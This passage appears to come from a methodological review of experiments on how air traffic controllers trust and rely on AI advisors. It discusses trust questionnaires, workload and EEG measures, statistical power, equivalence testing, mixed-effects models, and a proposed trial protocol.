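According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues developed the questionnaire by testing single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the questionnaire skews towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A score above the midpoint of 4 is therefore weak evidence that operators trust an advisor. Comparing scores between two displays is safer,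 provided the bias affects both equally.

The wording could produce such a skew. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" imply bad intentions, which few controllers would attribute to a conflict-resolution algorithm. Controllers who think its advice is poor can still reject both statements, and each rejection raises the combined score. The order could matter too, because people who have just considered whether a system is deceptive may rate its reliability differently. Researchers can randomise the order, but that wouldn't remove a skew caused by the wording.

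### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale because their ratings were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of about −0.95. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people online. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and another of an automated car, one working properly and the other failing. The failing chatbot, for example, claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The first two rows of the table give the average ratings, and the other two follow from them:

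| | Working chatbot | Failing chatbot | Working car | Failing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Distrust, reversed | 5.69 | 3.19 | 5.10 | 3.05 |
| Combined score | 5.04 | 2.50 | 4.52 | 2.47 |

Reverse-scored distrust was about one point higher than trust in every case. People were more willing to deny that a system was deceptive or harmful than to say they had confidence in it.

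The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust factors also fitted the answers better than a single-factor model, although one of its fit measures was still outside the recommended range. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

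They also acknowledge another explanation, which is that people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, and this can make one attitude look like two. The experiment does not settle whether distrust is a separate state of mind, but two scores are still more informative than one. For example, a newcomer with little reason yet for either trust or distrust might average 2 on both sets of statements. An experienced controller who has seen the advisor do well in some situations and badly in others might average 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. Both would get a combined score of 3.7.

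### Shorter and broader questionnaires

A twelve-statement trust questionnaire takes too long to answer after every advisory, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues selected three of the statements in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). These cover people's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. In one of their experiments, people read about an assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. On the full questionnaire, the average score was 5.05 for the good recommendation and 3.45 for the bad one. On the short version, the averages were 5.22 and 2.66. The short version separated the two assistants more clearly, but it contains no distrust statements.

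Many researchers measure trust with a single question. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) cites an early example: "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Such a question is easy to repeat during a task. However, one operator may answer by judging how often the system is right and another by judging how serious its mistakes are, and the researcher can't tell which of these each operator judged.

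Broader questionnaires have a different problem in trials of transparency. Körber's nineteen-item questionnaire, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the items "The system state was always clear to me" and "The system reacts unpredictably". Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers average all nineteen items into one trust score. A display that makes the advisor's state clearer could raise that score even if operators are no more willing to depend on the advisor. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the subscales separately.

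### When trust ratings and behaviour differ

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found a low average correlation between the two across people. Pharmer and colleagues report that, in the same review, changing an advisor's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

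In the first ship-navigation experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.45 with following the advice, so it accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how often students followed it. The experiment measured trust only once, after 40 encounters. Rough measures weaken correlations, so the true relationship may be stronger.

Even when trust predicts behaviour, it may not predict good decisions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8 percent of the variation in reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

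Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and 9 physicians judge an AI's recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, yet they accepted the wrong ones in half of 748 judgments. They rejected the right ones 16 percent of the time.

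Participants trusted wrong advice less than right advice and accepted it less often, but they still accepted half of it. The trust ratings alone would have shown that participants noticed some difference, but not how often they accepted wrong advice. The trust score also included how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, so it did not measure only trust.

Other studies disagree about how closely trust and behaviour are related. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite one study that found a strong relationship and others that found large differences between the two. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), trust scores were unrelated to how people used a robot's pointing cues. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) lists workload and risk among the other factors that influence whether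 people use automation. Consistent with this, controllers in the first MUFASA trial accepted more advice in busy traffic.

### When is a trust score worth having?

Trust scores could help predict whether people will use an advisor when they have a choice. In the first two experiments by McGrath and colleagues, trust and a few other factors explained 70 to 88 percent of the variation in people's stated intention to follow an AI system. This relationship is much stronger than those with actual behaviour, partly because the measures overlap. Someone who has just agreed that they can trust a system is likely to say they would follow it. The participants had also only read about the systems. A better test would let controllers switch a real advisor on or off over several weeks and check whether their earlier trust scores predict how long they leave it on.

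Trust scores can also help diagnose why operators ignore an advisor. Suppose two controllers each refuse 40 percent of its sound advice. One rates their trust at 2 out of 7 and mentions an error the advisor made the previous week. The other rates their trust at 6 but their confidence in their own solutions at 7. Evidence that the designers have fixed the error might persuade the first controller, but would probably have little effect on the second. Kohn and colleagues describe two questions for this purpose, one about trust and one about self-confidence, based on the theory that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves.

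Behaviour alone would not distinguish these two controllers. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) similarly points out that two people may both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy.

### Does trust follow reliability?

Because a display could persuade operators to trust a bad advisor, many researchers aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. Calibrated trust is high when the advisor is reliable and low when it is not.

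To test calibration, researchers have to vary the advisor's reliability and plot how operators respond. A seven-point trust rating is unsuitable on its own, because nobody can say whether a 5 is the correct amount of trust in an advisor that is right 80 percent of the time. Operators can instead estimate what percentage of advisories are right. The researcher then plots these estimates against the true figures, with perfect calibration as a diagonal line. A hypothetical trial might find:

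| Actual reliability | Average estimate | Advisories followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 78% |
| 75% | 78% | 82% |
| 90% | 84% | 86% |

Operators' estimates of the advisor's reliability rise by only 12 points when its actual reliability rises by 30. They overestimate its reliability when it is below 80 percent and underestimate it above that. Their behaviour changes even less than their estimates. Pharmer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research on diagnostic aids, where people depended more on reliable aids than on unreliable ones, but by less than the difference in reliability warranted.

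The diagonal is the right standard for operators' estimates of reliability, but not for the share of advisories they follow. Suppose operators in a two-option task correctly estimate that an advisor is right 80 percent of the time, then follow 80 percent of its advisories at random. They will choose correctly 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent if they always followed the advice. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but they cannot tell which advisories to refuse. The researcher also needs to plot the share followed separately for right and wrong advice.

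Operators also need enough experience to learn how reliable the advisor is. In 20 advisories, an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of making no mistakes, and one that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance. Many operators could not tell the two apart. In a short trial, researchers should compare more widely spaced levels of reliability or tell operators the advisor's record.

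Feedback does not guarantee calibrated trust either. Choudhury's participants learned after each patient whether the AI had been correct, and it was correct less than half the time. Yet their trust fell by only about half a point over the 21 patients, and the decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. The first four recommendations were all correct, which may have created a good impression that later errors did not undo.

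Researchers can test for such effects by giving one group an advisor that improves and another an advisor that gets worse, then comparing the groups' trust when both advisors are equally reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tracked trust as reliability rose or fell in two colour-identification experiments.

### Measuring workload

The simplest measure of workload is a single rating. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) had retired controllers rate their workload from 1 to 7 while handling simulated traffic approaching Phoenix. They caution that controllers change their strategy to cope with a more demanding task, so workload does not simply rise with demand. A controller might use wider, less efficient turns in heavy traffic and report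 the same workload as before. Researchers therefore need to compare both ratings and performance, using the same traffic in each condition.

An explanation could raise or lower workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that extra information may take effort to process, but may also make the system's performance easier to assess. A single workload rating shows only the net result of these two effects.

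NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload with six ratings from 0 to 100, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly people think they performed. In the original version, people also compare the six in all 15 pairs and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose each one becomes its weight. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

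Suppose a controller gives the ratings 70, 10, 60, 60, 40 and 30 in that order. The plain average is 45. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 880/15, or about 59. Important changes in individual ratings can cancel out in either total. For example, if an explanation raises mental demand by 15 points and lowers frustration by 15, the plain average stays at 45. The performance rating also depends on what the controller noticed, so someone who missed a developing conflict may think they did well.

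A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. A controller might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more of their attention. But responding to the tone adds work, and some controllers will neglect it to concentrate on the traffic while others will do the reverse. A task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls, is less artificial. With either kind of secondary task, researchers have to check performance on the main task as well.

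### Brain and eye measures can respond to the picture

EEG recordings of brain activity can track workload without interrupting the operator to ask for a rating. One common workload index divides theta activity at the front of the head by alpha activity over the parietal area, further back. Theta waves have about 4 to 8 cycles a second and tend to strengthen with mental effort. Alpha waves have about 8 to 12 cycles a second and tend to weaken when a person attends to something they see. A higher ratio therefore suggests a higher workload.

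Alpha activity also responds to visual stimulation. Suppose the theta reading is 6 and the alpha reading is 4 with a plain display, for a ratio of 1.5. If a colourful heat map reduces alpha to 3 and leaves theta at 6, the ratio rises to 2.0, although the operator may be thinking no harder about the traffic. A different layout can also change how often people blink and move their eyes, which produces electrical signals that electrodes at the front of the head pick up. Effects like these could have caused the EEG difference between ARTIMATION's displays.

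Eye tracking has similar problems. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, so pupil size can make a darker display seem more demanding than it is. People also look at more places when there are more objects on the screen, whether or not those objects help them.

To test whether the heat map raises the EEG ratio through its appearance or by making the work harder, researchers could measure the ratio while operators only look at each display and again while they use it to resolve conflicts. Suppose the ratio rises from 1.0 when looking to 1.5 when working with the plain display, and from 1.3 to 1.8 with the heat map. Working adds 0.5 in both cases, so the higher ratio with the heat map probably comes from its appearance.

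This control is imperfect, because an experienced controller may start solving a conflict without being asked. A second option is a scrambled heat map with the same colours, brightness and coloured area but no useful information. If it changes the ratio as much as the real one does, the explanation's content probably isn't causing the change. People might try hard to understand the scrambled version, so researchers should tell them that it means nothing. Researchers should also check that the index rises when traffic increases but the display stays the same. If it doesn't, it is a poor measure of workload in that task.

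Equipment can also affect the work. Pang and colleagues warn that intrusive sensors cause controllers stress and discomfort.

### Does the operator understand the advisor?

Controllers in MAHALO rated how well they understood why the system had made each suggestion. A controller could have given the top rating after inventing a plausible reason unrelated to how the system worked.

A prediction test is harder to pass by accident. The simulator stops just before an advisory appears, and the controller predicts which aircraft the advisor will recommend turning, in which direction and by how much. The researcher then compares the prediction with the advisory. If controllers have learned from an explanation how the advisor works, they should predict its advisories better in new conflicts, even with the explanation switched off.

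Conformance can inflate scores when controllers are tested on predicting the advisor's proposals. Suppose the advisor proposes the controller's own preferred solution in 14 of 20 conflicts. A controller who always predicts their own choice scores 70 percent without understanding the advisor. Only the other six conflicts test that understanding, so researchers need to include enough of them and score them separately.

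Researchers can also ask operators to pick out faulty advisories, such as those that overlook a climbing aircraft, and to say what went wrong. Asking what went wrong matters because a controller can reject a bad turn after looking only at the traffic. In a simpler version of this test, participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

An operator may be able to predict an advisor's choices without being able to find its faults. For example, someone may know that the advisor always turns the faster aircraft but not realise that it ignores climbing traffic. For safety, finding faults is usually more useful than predicting choices.

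### Situation awareness

Understanding the advisor is different from knowing what the traffic is doing, which is called situation awareness. A freeze-probe test measures situation awareness by stopping the simulator at an unexpected moment and blanking the screen. The controller then answers questions such as "Which aircraft are climbing?" and "Which pair will lose separation first if nobody acts?" The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's data.

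Operators can also rate their own awareness. This is quicker, but a controller who has not noticed an aircraft may report excellent awareness because they do not know they missed it. Self-ratings are better evidence of confidence, which matters because an overconfident controller may not check the advice.

Freeze probes test memory, but a controller who can find an altitude on the screen in a second does not need to memorise it. Repeated questions about climbing aircraft also prompt people to watch for those aircraft. Researchers can reduce this effect by varying the questions and including runs without a freeze. Another method leaves the display visible and measures how quickly the controller answers, but answering takes attention away from the traffic.

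### When to ask

MAHALO paused the simulation to collect ratings while controllers' opinions were fresh, but the pauses also gave controllers a rest and time to study traffic that would otherwise have kept moving. Being asked 18 times whether they agreed with an advisory may also have made them examine later ones more critically than they would at work. Researchers could measure this effect by pausing after a random half of the runs and comparing how controllers respond to the next advisory.

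The order of the questions matters too. Choudhury and colleagues placed the accept-or-reject question before the trust questions so that people would decide before reflecting on their trust. But all the questions were on one screen, so participants could have read the trust questions before deciding. Putting the trust questions on a later screen would have prevented this.

A single rating at the end of a session avoids interruptions, but recent or striking events can dominate it. Suppose two controllers each receive 19 sound advisories and one that would cause a loss of separation. The advisor is equally reliable for both, but a controller who sees the bad advisory last will probably rate it lower than one who sees it second. If the bad advisory always comes last in sessions with a new display, researchers may wrongly attribute the lower ratings to the display. They should vary when the errors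 occur but use the same timings for each display.

Brief ratings at natural breaks are a reasonable compromise. Kohn and colleagues also describe a method in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. This takes little time and shows which events changed their trust. It does not measure the level of trust, so researchers still need a fuller questionnaire at the beginning or end.

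## Which faults of design and analysis can mislead?

Most trials of AI advice with trained operators have too few participants for the number of questions they are meant to answer. They can easily miss a real effect, and testing many outcomes can also produce false ones. Other faults arise from what participants see and hear during the trial, such as repeated conflicts, advice that never fails, or instructions that omit how reliable the advisor is.

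### Small samples and null results

Power is the chance that a test gives a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. The table gives figures for a comparison in which every controller uses both displays, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the difference between each controller's results on the two displays.

| Controllers | Effect detectable with 80% power | Smallest observed effect that is significant |
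|---|---|---|
| 14 (MAHALO in Sweden) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 18 (MAHALO in Italy) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Suppose the effect of a richer display on agreement with the advice varies between controllers, with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. A study would then need 14 controllers to reliably detect an average change of 16 points, and 34 to detect a change of 10.

MAHALO's null result for transparency is therefore weak evidence that transparency has no effect. If the true effect on a rating were 0.3 standard deviations, the Swedish sample would detect it about 18 percent of the time and the Italian sample about 22 percent. Both samples would miss it nearly two thirds of the time.

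Small samples also exaggerate statistically significant effects. With 14 controllers, an observed effect has to reach 0.58 to be significant, so a true effect of 0.3 is detected only if chance nearly doubles it.

*Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, recommends calculating statistical power for a range of possible effects when researchers cannot recruit more people. *It makes you think* (2025), an experiment on critical thinking in office work with AI, reports such figures. With 12 people in each of two groups, it had a 47 percent chance of detecting a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 1.2. The effects it observed on its questionnaires were between 0.45 and 0.49.

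### How to report that an effect is small

As Lakens (2017) points out, researchers often wrongly conclude that there is no effect because a result is non-significant. An equivalence test can support a more limited claim, that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher decides before the trial what size of effect would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies within the chosen limits.

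In a hypothetical study, 18 controllers agree with the advice 4 points more, on average, when they see an explanation. The standard deviation of their differences is 20 points, and the researchers decided beforehand that a change of less than 10 points would not matter. An ordinary significance test gives p = .41, which a careless analyst would report as "no effect". The 90 percent confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 12.2 points. It rules out a 10-point decrease in agreement but not a 10-point increase, so the result is inconclusive.

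If 72 controllers produced the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.1 to 7.9 points. The researchers could then report that any effect was smaller than 10 points in either direction.

A Bayesian analysis of the data from the 18 controllers is more informative than "not significant" because it gives a probability for each range of effects. If the researchers treat all effects as equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 89 percent probability that the true effect is between −10 and 10 points, and an 11 percent probability that it is above 10. With so few controllers, the results can depend heavily on what the researchers assume beforehand, so they should also show the results under other reasonable assumptions.

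The result of an equivalence test depends on the limits the researchers choose. If they decide that a change of 30 points is too small to matter, almost any display will pass. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, another chapter of the same textbook, advises setting the limits in the original units, such as miles or rating points, and stating them whenever the conclusion appears.

### Many outcomes

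MAHALO had seven measures, two scenarios and two sites. Testing the effect of one factor on every measure in each scenario at each site takes 28 tests. If the factor had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 percent.

The tests in a real trial are not independent, because a controller who agrees with an advisory will probably also rate it as similar to their own solution. This makes a false positive somewhat less likely overall, but a false positive on one measure will often come with others on related measures. Three significant ratings from the same controllers may therefore be little stronger evidence than one.

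Westin and colleagues tested each factor separately on four of the seven measures, which makes 16 tests per factor. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.8 significant results in 16 tests. They found eight for conformance, none for transparency and one for the interaction between the two.

The eight significant results for conformance are far more than chance would explain, although the effects did not all favour the same kind of advice. The single significant interaction (p = .011) is about what chance would produce in 16 tests. Westin and colleagues corrected their follow-up comparisons for multiple testing but not these main tests. Holm's method, a standard correction, compares the smallest p-value with .05/16, the next with .05/15 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If it is applied to each set of 16 tests, four of the eight conformance results remain significant and the interaction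 does not.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing one primary outcome before the trial to answer the main question. Preregistration means publishing that choice before collecting the data, along with the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis. Readers can then see whether the researchers made a different outcome the primary one after seeing the results. Researchers can still explore other patterns, such as whether controllers who prefer wide margins respond differently, but they should present them as ideas to test in a new trial.

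### Many responses from few people

Suppose 16 controllers use a display with explanations and another 16 use one without. Each receives 18 advisories, for a total of 576 responses. Some controllers accept nearly everything and others are sceptical, so responses from the same person resemble each other. A simple test would wrongly treat all 576 responses as independent.

If two responses from the same controller have a correlation of 0.3, the 576 responses give about as much information on the difference between the groups as 94 independent ones. A test that treats all the responses as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.5.

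The explanation may help some controllers more than others, even when every controller uses both displays. If its effect on acceptance has a standard deviation of 20 points across 32 controllers, giving each controller more advisories cannot reduce the standard error of the average effect below 3.5 points.

A mixed-effects model takes account of both kinds of variation. It combines fixed effects, which are the average effects of the conditions, with random effects, which describe how individual operators and scenarios depart from those averages. For a trial with right and wrong advice, a suitable model is:

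z(probability of following) = β₀ + β₁E + β₂R + β₃ER + operator effects + scenario effects

Here E is 1 when the display includes an explanation and 0 otherwise, R is 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it is wrong, and z is the conversion used earlier to calculate sensitivity. Leaving out the random effects, the earlier worked example with an 80 percent reliable advisor gives these values:

- β₀ = 0.25, the tendency to follow wrong advice without an explanation.
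- β₁ = −0.78, the change in that tendency when there is an explanation.
- β₂ = 1.39, the sensitivity (d′) without an explanation.
- β₃ = 0.41, the gain in sensitivity from the explanation.

The last value measures whether explanations help operators tell right advice from wrong. The operator effects should include each operator's general willingness to follow advice and how much the explanation changes that operator's sensitivity. The scenario effects should include the same two quantities for each traffic situation.

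*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar model for a much larger experiment, in which 1,277 people used explanations to help them make 14,789 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a text. The model included a random effect for each participant and each of the 678 texts. It also allowed the effect of the explanations to differ between human and AI texts, because a pilot study had suggested that some explanations favoured the answer "human".

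### Why two scenarios are not enough

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers have to treat the situations in an experiment as a sample from a larger set if they want to generalise beyond them. Two scenarios are a very poor sample. Suppose an explanation raises agreement by 2 points in one scenario and 10 in the other. The average is 6 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect across the larger set runs from −45 to 57, even if the researchers measured both effects perfectly. Twelve scenarios with the same average and spread would give an interval from 2.4 to 9.6.

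Adding more controllers would make the estimates for the same two scenarios more precise, but it would not show whether the results hold in other scenarios. Leaving scenarios out of the statistical model doesn't solve this problem either. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) omitted a random effect for its nine scenarios, partly because including one could have reduced power. That is defensible if the conclusions are only about those nine, but the extra power comes from ignoring the uncertainty about other scenarios.

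MAHALO's researchers had good reason to repeat two scenarios, since each controller was available for only three hours and using the same conflicts in every condition meant that differences between conflicts could not explain differences between displays. But rotating conflicts across controllers gives the same protection. With 18 different conflicts, each controller sees each conflict once, in a condition that varies from controller to controller.

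### Recognition, practice and carry-over

Using more conflicts also makes them harder to recognise. Rotating the traffic picture disguises a conflict, but researchers should check that the disguise worked. At the end of the trial, they could show controllers a mixture of old and new traffic pictures and ask which they had seen before. If controllers do no better than guessing, recognition is unlikely to have affected the results much.

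Controllers can also learn about the advisor from one display and use that knowledge with another. Suppose half of them start with a plain display and make the right decision 70 percent of the time, while the other half start with an explanation and score 80 percent. The groups then swap displays. Those who move to the explanation rise to 80 percent, but those who move to the plain display stay at 80 because they remember how the advisor works. Over both sessions, the plain display averages 75 percent and the explanation 80, so the measured benefit is 5 points instead of the true 10.

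Counterbalancing the order of the displays does not remove this error. Researchers should also report the first session's results separately, because at that point nobody has used the other display. This comparison has less power, but a large discrepancy from the full results would reveal the problem.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between working with and without an advisor. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took account of changes with repeated use. They distinguish four effects, which hypothetical success rates can illustrate:

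| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the advisor vs never using it | 84% − 76% = +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use vs first use | 80% − 84% = −4 points |
| Global | Long use vs never using it | 80% − 76% = +4 points |
| Skilling | Losing the advisor after long use vs never using it | 73% − 76% = −3 points |

Many trials switch the advisor on and off at random from one decision to the next. If half of the encounters are assisted, and over-reliance and skill loss grow in proportion to use, operators in this example would eventually score about 82 percent with advice and 74.5 percent without it. The measured benefit would be 7.5 points, although the global effect is only 4, because the trial would understate over-reliance and its unassisted scores would come from operators whose own skills had already declined.

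Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to always have the advisor, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many participants. With five periods there are ten schedules, and each needs at least one person. When participants are scarce, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler design that compares only people who always have the advisor with people who never do. This design estimates the global effect efficiently but cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation.

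A trial can also be too short for participants to learn anything useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right.

In studies that gave explanations without feedback, human-AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pairs did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty interval included zero. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether they were right to follow the advice. Something else about the studies could also explain the difference, because none of them varied feedback experimentally and only 24 effect sizes came from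 conditions with both explanations and feedback.

### Conditions that leave no room for a difference

When scores are already near their maximum, as in MUFASA's follow-up trial, a ceiling effect can hide a real difference between conditions or create a misleading interaction. Suppose an explanation makes all advice seem more sound by the same amount, and this raises acceptance of unfamiliar advice from 60 to 80 percent. If controllers already accept 97 percent of familiar advice, the same increase in apparent soundness raises that figure only to about 99 percent. The researcher may conclude that explanations help only with unfamiliar advice, even though acceptance of familiar advice had little room to rise. A pilot trial can reveal a ceiling in time to make the conflicts harder or choose a finer measure.

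Conditions can also overlap in content. If "personal" and "optimised" advice recommend the same turn for 40 percent of controllers, a true difference of 10 points between them will appear as 6. Detecting the smaller difference takes nearly three times as many controllers. Researchers can compare the advisories before the trial and replace conflicts in which the two are nearly the same. They still need a manipulation check, which MAHALO's personal advice failed in one Italian scenario.

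A study can mislead by comparing a new design with a weak alternative. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human testing in only 0.7 percent of the papers it examined. Many of those tests only asked people whether something was explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that had obvious grammatical or logical errors. Studies should compare a new display with the best one that operators already use.

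Baselines need enough participants too. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking a language model's answers, included a group of ten who worked without AI. With ten people, the 95 percent confidence interval for an average extends about 0.7 standard deviations in each direction, so a baseline of that size can reveal only large benefits or harms. Where possible, the same controllers should work both with and without AI.

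### What participants know about the task

If researchers tell controllers that every advisory is safe, controllers can reasonably save effort by accepting advisories without checking them, so it would be a mistake to call this overreliance.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) generalize this point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call decisions biased or flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision. Participants need to know the available actions, how the researchers will score the results, and enough about the advisor and the situation to judge how likely each outcome is.

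The scoring of errors can change how often an operator should follow advice. An operator with a sensitivity of 1.81, whose advisor is right 80 percent of the time, should follow about 95 percent of the right advice and 44 percent of the wrong advice if following wrong advice is as bad as refusing right advice. If following wrong advice is ten times as bad, the same operator should follow only about two thirds of the right advice and 8 percent of the wrong advice. If operators are not told the scoring, two equally capable operators could behave in these two ways, and the researcher could not tell which was relying on the advisor inappropriately.

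Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their decisions. Another common fault was to tell participants the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, then show them cases on which its accuracy was different.

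Some results of such studies remain valid despite this criticism. If researchers randomly assign people to two displays and one group makes more correct decisions, the researchers can conclude that the display caused the improvement, but not that the other group reasoned badly.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that the requirement suits only "small-world" problems, in which people know the possible actions and outcomes. In "large-world" problems, part of the difficulty is working out what the goals and options are. Their example is a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, and is injured. The hiker might have done better to ask whether to go on at all. They argue that researchers who turn large-world problems into well-defined ones remove what makes them hard.

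Hullman and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that researchers may want to study what people value in an open-ended situation, but would call that work descriptive. Researchers could first measure how people weigh the outcomes, then give those weights to new participants in a trial that evaluates decisions.

Both arguments apply to air traffic control, but to different parts of the job. Keeping two aircraft 5 miles apart is close to a small-world problem, so researchers can state the limit, the advisor's reliability and the penalty for a loss of separation. Deciding how to reorganise a sector when a storm closes part of it is much more open. Researchers can describe how an advisor changes the options controllers consider, but they have no agreed standard for calling the controllers' choices wrong.

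Telling controllers the advisor's exact reliability may also seem artificial, since operators normally learn it from experience. Practice with feedback is a reasonable alternative if it includes enough wrong advice.

### Scripted advisors

Many trials use no working AI system. Researchers write the advice in advance, as in the London intensive-care experiment, or replay human solutions, as in MUFASA. Raees and Papangelis found that 7 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance in their review used a simulated AI.

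Scripting the advice lets researchers control exactly when it is wrong and give the same advice with two different displays. This makes it a good way to study how people respond to a particular error. But it cannot show which errors a learned model would make, how often, or whether they would be easy to notice.

A trial with scripted advice can greatly overestimate how well controllers catch a learned model's errors if the script spreads its errors evenly but the model errs mostly in hard conflicts. Suppose controllers face 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, and catch 90 percent of wrong advice in the easy conflicts but 40 percent in the hard ones. A script that spreads 20 errors evenly across the conflicts puts 16 in easy ones and 4 in hard ones, so controllers catch 16 of the 20. A learned model that is also 80 percent reliable might make 4 errors in easy conflicts and 16 in hard ones,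 and controllers would then catch only 10.

Explanations raise a similar problem, because a researcher who writes both the advice and the explanation will usually make them consistent. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and others on imperfect explanations, where an AI's answer can be right and its explanation wrong, or the reverse. A controller who finds a scripted explanation useful might be misled by one that a model generates.

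Researchers can keep much of the control that scripting offers by first running a working model on many simulated conflicts without showing anyone its advice. They can then select from the recorded advice and explanations, including the model's actual errors, and replay the same selection to every group. If the trial uses more errors than the model normally makes, they should say so and keep the mix of easy and hard conflicts realistic. This method still leaves out how a model and an operator would influence each other over time.

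### A protocol for a better trial

The following design tests whether a more transparent display helps controllers tell right advice from wrong, and whether this depends on conformance.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 64 licensed controllers from several control centres |
| First session | Each controller solves 32 different conflicts by hand. The recordings provide the operator-alone baseline and the conformal advice. |
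| Second and third sessions | The same conflicts return in disguise, each with one advisory. Controllers use one display per session, in balanced order. |
| Display | Either the advised turn alone, or the turn with its expected separation and the aircraft that the advisor took into account |
| Conformance | Half of the advisories use the controller's usual aircraft and direction of turn. The other half use a different approach. |
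| Wrong advice | 8 of the 32 advisories in each session, based on recorded errors of a working model. Each conflict comes with right advice for some controllers and wrong advice for others. |
| Instructions | Controllers learn that about a quarter of the advice is wrong and how the researchers will score outcomes. They practise with feedback on other conflicts. |
| Other baselines | The simulator carries out every advisory automatically. A few extra conflicts without advice in the later sessions measure the effect of practice. |
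| Checks | Controllers rate how similar the advice is to their own solution, estimate the separation it will produce and try to pick out repeated conflicts at the end. |
| Primary outcome | The difference in sensitivity (d′) between the two displays |
| Secondary outcomes | Losses of separation, closest distance, extra distance flown, response time and the interaction with conformance |
| Analysis | A preregistered mixed-effects model with random effects for operators and conflicts, and a stated smallest gain that would matter |

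The researchers also need a rule for scoring advice that the controller edits. They could count right advice as followed if the controller turns the same aircraft in the same direction, and wrong advice as followed only if the controller's instruction keeps the error. For example, a controller who changes an unsafe 15-degree turn to a safe 30-degree one has corrected the advice.

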